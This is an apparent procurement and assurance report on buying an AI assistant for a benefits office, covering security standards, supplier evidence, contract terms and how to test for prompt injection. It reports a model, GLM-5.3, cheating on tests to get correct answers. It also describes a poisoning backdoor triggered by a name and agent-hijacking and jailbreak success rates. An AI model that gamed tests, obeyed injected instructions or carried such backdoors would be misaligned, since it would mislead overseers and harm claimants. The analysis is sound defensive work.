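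The office can test for "AI system failure" much more easily, by switching the assistant off for an afternoon and seeing whether caseworkers can still process claims. The NCSC also wants designers to consider how they would notice a sudden rise in errors, since they cannot rely on the model to report it. The office could insert deliberately wrong summaries during a trial and count how many the staff catch.

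### Why the issuers avoid pass marks

The NCSC stated that its principles "do not provide a checklist" and are not a framework for grading a system. It avoided a checklist because it thought many of the defences researchers have proposed for machine learning might be imperfect or untested outside research. A list of required defences would therefore invite the box-ticking that Spencer warned about.

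Another reason is that organisations differ. NCSC and CISA caution that not all of their guidelines will apply directly to every organisation, because attackers and uses vary.

NIST (2026) explained in an essay for an April workshop that its draft Profile rates each security outcome as high, moderate or foundational priority. An organisation can raise or lower a rating to suit its needs, risk tolerance or resources. This is sensible for planning, but two agencies could use the Profile and reach opposite conclusions about the same product. An agency short of money could also lower a priority because the work is expensive, even though the danger is unchanged.

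CEN-CENELEC's draft comes closer to a test because it aims to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. But when a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may substitute another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. An assessor then has to decide whether the justification is good enough.

ETSI's standard refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to evaluate systems against the standard's provisions. That document was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* by techUK, a British technology trade association. A common method could make reports from different assessors easier to compare, but assessors still could not verify that a system resists unknown attacks.

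Officials therefore cannot get a yes-or-no answer from the guidance. "The supplier follows the Guidelines" is too vague to justify approval, because the supplier may have decided for itself which parts apply. The office has to set its own pass conditions and decide beforehand which requirements are essential. The assessor can then report each requirement as met, not met or not verified.

Adding these results into a score would be a mistake, because a supplier could satisfy 71 of ETSI's 72 items and fail only the one that limits the system's permissions, which may be the most important one for the benefits office. Counting unverified items as passes is worse, since it rewards a supplier for withholding evidence. An official may still accept an unverified item, but the assessment should record this as a decision to take a risk.

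### Legal force and uptake

None of the finished texts in the table is compulsory by itself. In the United States, the overlays have the closest link to binding rules. FIPS 200, a compulsory federal standard, requires agencies to use controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to protect their systems, except for national security systems. The overlays will help agencies adapt those controls to AI. Agencies already have to meet the underlying requirements for access limits, logging and incident response for their AI systems, and an agency that ignored an overlay would still have to meet them.

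Companies have to follow EN 304 223 only if a law or contract requires it, although the label "European Standard" can lead buyers to think otherwise. ETSI set 30 September 2026 as the date by which national standards bodies had to adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting ones, but that obligation applies only to those bodies.

The EU AI Act is binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, although a tool that only summarises letters may fall outside it. CEN-CENELEC is writing a standard to support this article at the European Commission's request. If the Commission accepts the finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal,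 providers that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, though they will still be able to show compliance in other ways. ETSI also presents EN 304 223 as support for the Act, but publication as a European Standard does not create that presumption.

A public body can make any of these texts binding on a supplier through a contract. The AI Standards Hub, a British programme that helps organisations use AI standards, lists supplier requirements and procurement among the intended uses of ETSI's standard. A clause that says only "the supplier shall comply with EN 304 223" would make the standard's vague provisions part of the contract, and the parties could later disagree about what "withstand" means. The benefits office would do better to write its own requirements into the contract, with the evidence and pass conditions. It should also name the edition of any text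 it cites, particularly the UK Code, which the government has said it will update to match ETSI's standard.

Published figures show more about how widely the guidance is supported than how widely it is used. In the UK government's 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents chose to take part, however, and an organisation can endorse a principle without following it. Neither the Code nor the ETSI (2026) announcement of the European Standard gives the number of organisations that have adopted the provisions. The NCSC invited feedback on how organisations had implemented the 2023 Guidelines, but voluntary feedback would not provide a reliable count either. The benefits office therefore has little reason to assume that a typical supplier already follows this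 advice, and should ask each bidder for evidence.

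## Checking the supplier and the supply chain

The benefits office can learn a good deal about a bidder before anyone tries the assistant, by asking for documents, searching public records and negotiating the contract. It also has to check the model's developer, the cloud company and anyone who sold the developer training data. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, quote a government interviewee who called the origin of data the "biggest issue" with AI from outside suppliers.

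### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it proves | What it only asserts | How the office can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation, a signed statement about the supplier's practices | Someone at the company took responsibility for the statement | Staff follow the practices | Ask for the records of one recent release |
| Software bill of materials | The supplier can produce a list of components | The list is complete and current | Scan the files, if the supplier delivers any |
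| AI bill of materials | The supplier has named its models and datasets | It used no others | Ask the model's developer to confirm, and compare model files where they are public |
| System card, a document on a product's design, testing and limits | The supplier has described its tests | The tests were fair, and the card includes the bad results | Read the full test reports and repeat a sample |
| Record of past vulnerabilities | Certain flaws became public, and fixes followed on certain dates | No serious flaws remain | Compare the supplier's dates with those of the people who reported the flaws |
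| Ownership records | Who owned the company when it filed them | Nobody else controls it | Search company registers, and repeat the search for the developer and cloud company |
| Contract term | The office has a legal right | The supplier can and will honour it | Use the right once during the trial |

A software bill of materials is most useful when someone announces a flaw in a common component, because the office can search the list instead of waiting to hear from the supplier. The list does not show that any component is safe, and it is harder to check for a hosted product because the office has no files to scan. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB's director, Russell Vought (2026), told agencies that want such a list for a cloud platform to ask for one covering the "runtime production environment", meaning the software actually serving customers,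 which may differ from the developers' own files.

An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the components listed in a software bill of materials. The assistant's list might name the underlying model, its version and the data the supplier used to adapt it. This could show the office that a domestic supplier depends on a foreign developer, which a search of the supplier's ownership would miss.

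A supplier may have no published vulnerabilities only because nobody has looked for them, so one with 40 published flaws, each fixed within weeks, could be a safer choice. Suppliers can change a hosted product without announcing it, so reports of prompt injection may never become public. The office therefore also needs the supplier's own list of reports and repairs.

An owner or a government may be able to force a company to hand over data or alter a product. The office therefore needs to know who owns each company, where it is based, where its computers are and which staff can reach the case files from abroad. These facts show who could apply pressure, but they are not evidence that anyone has. A company whose owners raise no concerns can still have poor security.

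### The US attestation rule

For a few years, US federal agencies had to obtain a self-attestation from software producers before using certain third-party software. OMB memorandum M-22-18 introduced this requirement in September 2022. Producers had to state that they followed secure development practices based on NIST's. CISA wrote the common form, and a second memorandum, M-23-16, adjusted the rules in 2023. The standard process took effect across the government in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

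The Biden administration also wanted to write the process into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration withdrew the instruction to do so, and that many in industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the form. On 23 January 2026 Vought rescinded both memoranda.

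No other compulsory form has replaced CISA's. Agencies must keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that suit their own risks. They may still use the old form, or write a contract term requiring a bill of materials on request. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), the earlier material survives as discretionary resources. Vought made each agency head responsible for the security of what runs on the agency's network.

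Vought argued that mandatory attestation imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and rewarded compliance over real investment in security. He also argued that it diverted agencies from writing their own requirements and neglected insecure hardware. Some security practitioners agreed. One, quoted in Manufacturing.net's *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*, said the rules had become "compliance-by-paperwork" and recommended penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in. Vought's memorandum gives no figures for the cost of the old process or its effect on security, so it does not show whether the benefits justified the burden.

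One argument for a mandatory form is that suppliers can answer the same questions once. Morrison Foerster expects the new "ad hoc approach" to create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government. A common form also helps small agencies, because a large software company can ignore a questionnaire from one benefits office but would find it harder to refuse a condition of selling to any agency. An executive who has to sign a statement also has a reason to ask the engineers whether it is true.

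These arguments are partly about different things. Attestation is weak evidence that a product is secure, as its critics say, but it is an easy way to establish who is responsible if the statement turns out to be false. The old form would have been less useful for AI anyway, because it covered how a company develops software and had no questions about training data or prompt injection. The assistant's supplier could have completed it truthfully without telling the office much about the model. Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, pointed out in the Manufacturing.net article that agencies can still require attestations in individual contracts. The benefits office can do so too, though it now has to write the questions and get the supplier to agree to them itself.

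### The CETaS method

The most detailed published procedure for checking an AI supplier comes from the UK's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute. Powell and Oswald developed it there for national security bodies that use AI built at least partly by outsiders. They drew on interviews with 28 people from government, industry and universities, and a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

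The agencies began with the documents that developers already produce. A model card is a short file on a model's purpose, training data and known limits, while a system card also covers the safeguards and other components around the model. Both often mixed claims with evidence, and suppliers tended to promote their products instead of setting out the limitations. With a long, free-form card such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, readers could also be persuaded by the evidence in it and not notice what was missing.

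Powell and Oswald therefore proposed a fixed template with a space for evidence beside each instruction, so a reviewer can see at once which instructions have no evidence entered.

| Part of the card | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary | The system, its uses, the people responsible and the main concerns | Contacts at each organisation, licence details and review dates |
| 2. Mission and law | Who will use the system and why, prohibited uses, and alternatives without AI | The legal basis, the contract and a comparison with the current method |
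| 3. Supply chain | Who carried out each stage, and the origin of the data, hardware, computing power and models | Dataset audits, reports of site visits, supplier questionnaires and checks on the supplier's other customers |
| 4. Performance and security | How well the system does the intended job and resists attack | Test results with reasons for the chosen measures, red-teaming reports, compliance with standards, and known residual risks |
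| 5. Ethics | Fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy | Impact assessments, external audits and fairness tests |
| 6. Later review | Staff training, monitoring, updates and reassessment | Training plans, a way for users to report errors, and a timetable |

The buyer completes the second part alone, since only the buyer knows its mission and legal powers. The supplier and buyer should fill in the supply-chain part together. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can try to compel disclosure through the contract. If that fails, the buyer enters what it can find and decides whether to accept the risk that remains after all the checks (the residual risk).

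The security part of the template is the least developed. For example, the template accepts compliance with the NCSC's principles as evidence, although the NCSC did not write them for grading a system. One official told Powell and Oswald that documenting AI security needed "way, way more research". Powell and Oswald wanted national security bodies to list approved assurance techniques and advise on choosing between them, but left that to later work.

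Powell and Oswald treated contracts as essential because a template cannot make a supplier answer. Their recommended terms would let the buyer or an independent party carry out audits and spot checks. A supplier worried about trade secrets could give the material to a trusted third party for inspection. Other terms would require the supplier to document where datasets came from, report and repair faults, and keep a dated copy of the system when it causes harm, since a later version might behave differently. Buyers could also restrict the supplier's use of their data to improve its products. Powell and Oswald pointed to model clauses from Amsterdam and the European Union, and urged government lawyers to draft versions for Britain.

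The template separates the people who supply evidence from those who judge it. One interviewee suggested that a board with technical, legal and ethical expertise should advise a senior responsible officer. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, already had a system called Bailo that put each model card through a technical review and a policy review. But the necessary experts were scarce, and approvers could be reluctant to take final responsibility for a system that no one person fully understood. Powell and Oswald concluded that this responsibility belongs with senior management, as it does for other risks. They also warned that internal reviewers might judge their own organisation's systems too leniently, and suggested bringing in people from industry on secondment. Secondees from a company that hopes to sell to the agency would also have a conflict of interest.

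No public evidence shows that a national security body has used the full method. Powell and Oswald illustrated it with hypothetical cases and recommended real trials. The UK government's catalogue of assurance techniques lists The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, and the entry describes the method's benefits and limitations but mentions no agency that has adopted it. A later Imperial College London report on AI security cites the study, but this shows only that people still refer to it. An intelligence agency might well use the template without announcing it. Powell and Oswald meant the template as a starting point for regular revision, but no revised version appears to be public.

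The benefits office could use the template anyway, replacing the intelligence law with the rules on claimants' records, but it would need reviewers with time to read the answers. The Alan Turing Institute lists the need for "significant organisational capacity" as a limitation, along with suppliers' reluctance to share information.

### Federal contract terms in late 2026

American agencies have more contract language to work with than Powell and Oswald's readers had in 2024. In April 2025, OMB told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to favour American AI products and to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. In December 2025, it told agencies buying language models, in memorandum M-26-04, to ask for basic documents, including a model, system or data card.

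The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies buy through, sets the most specific terms. It published drafts of an AI clause in March and June 2026, and the final version took effect on 19 October. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, so it applies as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Officials may also add the clause to existing contracts, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

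The clause covers purchases of language models, chatbots, agents and similar products that handle government data, but not AI that a contractor uses only internally. It overrides conflicting commercial terms, including online terms of service that users accept with a click, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This matters for the benefits office's third claim, about where case-file text goes, because a supplier could otherwise reserve wider rights in its standard terms.

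The contractor has 72 hours to notify the government of a material violation of the clause and seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, makes its output more biased or degrades its performance. The government may run its own automated assessments and may suspend use of the model at any time. If the government terminates an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor has to pay the cost of removing the product only up to 25% of the order's value, and the agency has to cover the rest.

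The office can rely more on its right to suspend use, which doesn't require the supplier's help, than on its right to notice of a change. Notice depends on the supplier recognising that the change made things worse and agreeing that the effect was material. If a new version writes better summaries but is easier to deceive, the supplier might report only the improvement. The office could ask in its own contract for advance notice of every new model version and a chance to test it before the change. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement to private buyers and credits GSA's clause with combining notice, access to the successor model and tests by the buyer.

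Suppliers had objected most to how far the clause extended down the supply chain. The June draft applied the clause's duties to developers and service providers that might have no contract with the government's supplier, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The contractors' trade association PSC (2026) called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

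GSA largely accepted this. The final clause extends the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is sensible for protecting privacy but leaves a gap in security. A company could train the assistant's model and hand it to the supplier without ever seeing a case file. These duties would not cover that company, even if a backdoor was planted in the model during training. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and shows compliance partly by collecting attestations from them. Attestation has therefore returned to federal AI contracts in a narrower form, nine months after OMB made the general form optional.

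### What suppliers keep private

Suppliers rarely disclose their full training data, the weights of their commercial models or the internal tests that their products failed. Some of their reasons are legitimate. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a list of successful attacks would help attackers. Powell and Oswald also heard that worries about copyright and intellectual property kept suppliers from being open about their data. But the same commercial reasons apply when the withheld information is embarrassing, and an outsider cannot easily tell when that is the case.

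Of the three, records of failed tests would probably help the benefits office most. They would show which attacks worked, what the supplier changed afterwards and whether anyone then repeated the attacks. The supplier could share these records in confidence. But a supplier may have few failures to report because it tested carelessly.

The weights would be of little direct use to the office because nobody can read a model's future behaviour from them. People can read the training data, but there may be more of it than any team could get through. Another difficulty is that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, once someone adds clean data, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning*.

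Their experiments mostly used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. In one experiment, the examples were lists of numbers that contained no German. A model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 of these lists in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. A second model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, in reply to requests that did not mention Michael. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

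Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast explains the result. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so training on these lists alone cannot separate them and tends to link the odd behaviour with the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the behaviour, so training on both links the behaviour to the name. The clean data had the strongest effect when it closely resembled the poisoned data, and unrelated text often had none.

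Another experiment found the same effect with harmful behavior. Its poisoned examples showed a model gaming the way its work was graded, under a prompt that asked it to do so. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed close to that of the untrained model, so a tester who used only ordinary prompts would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

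The researchers used small models and poisoned data they had made themselves. They did not test the initial training of a language model or full fine-tuning of larger models. With enough poisoned examples, some models also learned the behaviour without any clean data. The study shows that an auditor could train a test model on a suspicious dataset, find no effect and wrongly clear the dataset, but it does not show that commercial models contain such backdoors.

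This makes assurances about separate datasets less useful to a buyer. Suppose the assistant's supplier buys example summaries from two companies and fine-tunes its model on both. Each company could truthfully report that its own data had no harmful effect. Only the supplier has both datasets, and it would still need to guess the trigger to find the backdoor by testing. Records of origin are still useful, because the supplier could use them to identify which model versions to withdraw.

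### Open-weight and hosted models

A buyer can inspect more of an open-weight model than of a hosted one. It can scan the model file for malicious code and check the file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file does, against the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file after the developer computed the fingerprint. The buyer can also keep that version for as long as it likes and test attacks on it without the developer's permission.

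None of this reveals how the developer trained the model. GSA's clause defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are public but whose training code and data are not. A "fully open" model's code and datasets are also public, so outsiders can examine them, within the limits that Clarke and colleagues found. Contractors do not have to pass the clause's rules on foreign control down to fully open models, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had objected that an earlier draft might exclude open-source AI. GSA's distinction is defensible, because publishing the weights does not let anyone check the training data for tampering.

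With a hosted model, the office sees only the answers. It cannot confirm which version produced them or whether the supplier has changed the model. It could send the same test letters every week and look for differences, but the assistant's answers vary even when the model stays the same, so a small change would be hard to spot. For most other facts about the model, the office depends on the supplier's documents, on government tests of the model where they exist, or on a paid assessor with better access.

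Many products fall between the two. For example, a supplier may run an open-weight model on its own cloud service. The office can then inspect the public file, but it has to trust that the supplier is running that file and has not fine-tuned it. A contract can require the supplier to run the unmodified file, and an audit of the supplier's computers could check that it does.

Open-weight models are easier to inspect than hosted ones, but an agency with few engineers may still be better off with a hosted model, provided that the assistant's permissions limit the damage a compromised model could do. If the benefits office ran an open-weight model itself, it would have to secure the computers, watch for attacks and install improved versions. Attackers could also download the same weights and practise on them in private. The developer of a hosted model can block a new attack for all its customers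 at once.

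## Testing the model and the application

The benefits office can learn little from documents and contract terms about how the assistant will handle a hostile letter. A test provides direct evidence, even if the model is hosted and the office will never see its weights. But a test can prove very little if the attacks are weak or there are too few attempts.

### Designing the test

A tester begins by choosing a harm. The office's fourth claim already covers one, in which hidden instructions in a case file change an important fact in the summary. If the office later lets the assistant send email, leaking a claimant's file becomes another harm to test. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 study by CAISI, shows why each harm needs its own result. (CAISSI's published tests mostly carry its earlier name, CAISI.) CAISI staff tried to make an agent carry out five malicious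 tasks and succeeded in 57% of attempts on average, but the rate varied by task. Stealing a user's files succeeded much less often, while running a malicious program, which could enable many other attacks, had a high success rate.

The tester then builds realistic tasks, using case files as long and untidy as the ones caseworkers deal with, including scanned letters and doctors' abbreviations. The claimants should be invented so that the test can't leak real records. Some files should contain no attack, because otherwise a product that refused to summarise anything would get a perfect score.

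The tester should put attacks into the other files, everywhere an outsider could put text. The tester should develop the attacks on one set of files and measure them on another. Otherwise, the tester may only learn how well an attack fits one particular file. CAISI developed its attacks on a random selection of tasks, then tried them on tasks it had held back.

Before the first run, the tester records the model version, system prompt, tools, safeguards and any setting that affects how long the model works or how much its answers vary. Small differences in this setup can change the results. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from a Chinese company, mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

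Because a model can answer the same task differently each time, the tester runs each task more than once and scores every run by a rule written in advance. The rule has to settle borderline questions, such as whether a summary that omits a fact counts as changing it. Evaluators often use another model to grade large tests, so people should check a sample of its grades.

Testers should also check how the model reached its answers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers in tests by the company Irregular. A grader that checked only the answers would have given it full marks. Faults in the test itself can also distort scores. CAISI's staff spent several days improving the public test framework they used in the 2025 study, including fixing bugs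 in its scenarios.

The tester's report should give the number of attempts and successes, the range of true success rates consistent with those numbers, the version tested, the settings used and the test date.

Most of these steps would be familiar to anyone who tests ordinary software. In November 2024 CISA argued that AI red-teaming should be part of the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that engineers already apply to software. Verification means checking a product against its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. On this view, the office should handle a successful prompt injection like any other serious bug. Someone records it, the supplier fixes it, and the tester tries the attack again before release.

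CISA's argument is convincing about process, because red-teaming that is separate from ordinary testing can produce an alarming report that no engineer has to act on. The argument is less helpful for deciding whether a repair has worked. An engineer who corrects a faulty line of code can usually explain why the fault will not return, but a supplier that retrains a model to resist one hostile letter may find that a reworded letter still works.

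### How many attempts are enough

A tester can support the office's claim by making about 300 independent attempts, if none succeeds. At 95% confidence, the exact upper bound on the success rate is then 0.994%, the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^300 equals 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts, a shortcut known as the rule of three, gives almost the same answer, 1%.

If one of the 300 attempts succeeded, the observed rate would be only 0.33%, but the upper bound would rise to about 1.6%, which is too high for the office's claim. To support the claim, the tester would need 473 attempts with no more than one success, or 628 with no more than two. The office has to choose one of these plans before testing starts. If the tester keeps adding attempts until the upper bound is low enough, the product gets several chances to pass and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

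A short test can also fail good products. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, well within the claim, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a success. With 773 attempts and up to three successes allowed, its chance of passing is about 46%. The longer test is just as hard to pass for an assistant whose true rate is 1%, but it takes more than twice as many attempts.

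A system that meets the claim may still be too risky, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Posting 200 letters costs little compared with what a fraudulent claim could pay.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but in many tests they aren't. The 300 attempts might be 30 letters tried ten times each. If a letter that fails once always fails, the tester has learned about only 30 letters, and the upper bound is nearly 10% instead of 1%.

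CAISI's results show how much success can depend on the task. Its average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt at each to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 attempts at each task would almost certainly have succeeded, and the average would have been close to 100%. It reached only 80% because some tasks remained hard however often CAISI tried them. The single-attempt average was therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do. NIST argues in its guidance AI 800-3 that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model to analyse their results. For the office's test, this would mean stating whether the unit of analysis is a letter or an attempt.

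### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can choose which letter to send, so the average success rate across the tester's collection can understate the risk. If one hostile letter in 100 always works and the others never do, the average is 1%, but an attacker who finds that letter can succeed every time.

In a 2025 study, CAISI measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are tailored to a model. It used AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, messaging and banking tools. The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that they had not used to develop the attacks.

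The testers had developed these attacks only in the office environment, but the attacks also worked in the other three. A real attacker might therefore need to know little about the benefits office's own system. The model is long out of date, and its percentages do not apply to current models. But testing the same model with old attacks and with new ones could still lead a buyer to opposite decisions.

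CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a larger exercise, a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model. With an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, this result would be likely even if attacks rarely worked. At a success rate of one in 5,000, that many attempts would produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

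The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that beat a resistant model were particularly likely to work on a less resistant one, but not the other way round. A tester who has only attacks that once beat less resistant models may therefore badly underestimate the risk to a more resistant one.

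Defences that passed tests with fixed sets of attacks have failed against attackers who adapted to the defences. The office's testers should therefore be able to see the assistant's answers and adjust their attacks. They can then report how many attempts or hours they needed for the first success, which gives some idea of the effort a real attacker would need. A fixed set is still useful for comparing products or retesting after an update, because each product or version faces the same attacks.

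### Government results on recent models

In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Three of the American models were from OpenAI and one was from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on the American models. In a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, GovConExec reported that DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of malicious requests and the American models with 8%.

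The hijacking result is the relevant one for the benefits office, but the office can't decide from a ratio alone. A rate twelve times as high could be 6% or 60%, depending on whether the baseline is 0.5% or 5%. An office that planned to check every summary might tolerate 6% but would certainly reject 60%.

GLM-5.2 did much better less than a year later. CAISI used a private benchmark in which agents worked with invented emails, calendars and documents. It tried 31 publicly available attacks, with four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination of task and hiding place, CAISI chose the attack that worked best on a development set, much as a real attacker would practise first, and then measured it on a separate test set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

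CAISI then used an automated system that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. A reader who saw only the first result could have concluded that GLM-5.2 was immune. The second result is narrower, though, because it covers one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs of the search.

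CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards that the public gets, including any filters around the model, but tested GLM-5.2 without additional filters. The comparison reflects what a buyer would get in each case, if the buyer of GLM-5.2 added no protection. It does not show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

Most of the other recent government results concern how well models attack other systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluates Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let it run any code it chose. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take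 a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten, and 26% to 88% for six in ten. These ranges overlap, so the network test alone would be weak evidence. The exploit results and the average number of steps completed, 17 versus 28.5, make the conclusion much stronger. The network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it.

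GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the exploit benchmark in the joint assessment. CAISI's own assessment, released six days earlier, had given it 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Neither publication explains the difference, which does not affect the ranking. However, an agency with a pass mark of 23% would have reached a different decision depending on which score it used.

The two institutes' other findings on GLM-5.2 largely agree. Both found its cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, although UK AISI placed GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer attacks. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

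Anyone can run an open-weight model without its safeguards, so the benefits office should assume that attackers have tools only a few months behind the best. Its red team should use tools at least as good as the attackers'.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026 and found it more capable at cyber tasks than any other open-weight model. In their own tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Anthropic's protected models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so a buyer should give more weight to the government's findings where the two overlap.

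All four model evaluations that CAISSI has listed since May 2026 are of Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. An office buying an assistant built on a hosted American model will therefore find little public government testing that focuses on the model, and none that covers the assistant.

### What a passed test leaves open

Ordinary testing cannot show that a model has no hidden behaviour, because the tester would have to guess the trigger, such as the name Michael in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues. Even if the tester knew the trigger was three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities.

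A test result also applies only to the uses that the test covered. If every hostile letter was in English, the office has learned little about letters in Spanish. If the files were ten pages long, it doesn't know whether the assistant becomes easier to deceive when a file runs to two hundred pages. The tester can widen the range of files, but staff will find new uses for the assistant once they have it. The office should write down which uses the test covered, so that managers can tell when staff go beyond them.

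The supplier may also deliver something different from what the tester examined. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warned that tests of Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. The developer of a hosted model could give an evaluator one version and customers another, by mistake or to get a better score. The office can reduce this risk by testing through the same account and settings that its staff will use. It can also limit what the assistant is able to do, so that an attacker who deceives it in a way the test missed can do less damage.

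### Who gets access to test

The office can test the assistant as a customer, and GSA's contract clause gives the government the right to run its own automated assessments. An ordinary customer account is enough for a prompt-injection test, but not for every evaluation. CAISI needed developers' cooperation to measure the full capabilities of several American models, because it ran them with some safeguards switched off. Evaluators of closed models therefore depend on the companies they evaluate. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without the developer's cooperation because it could download the weights.

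Most agencies lack the staff to design tests like CAISI's. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help GSA develop guidelines for assessing AI before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). The work centres on USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and buy AI products. In July NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a service that will grade models in selected areas on data that only the service provides (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Suppliers cannot train their models on test data they have never seen, so the grades should be more trustworthy than scores on public benchmarks, but the benefits office would still have to test its own configuration.

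### Executive Order 14409 and unpublished tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The order told federal agencies to create a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director and the director of CISA (Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026).

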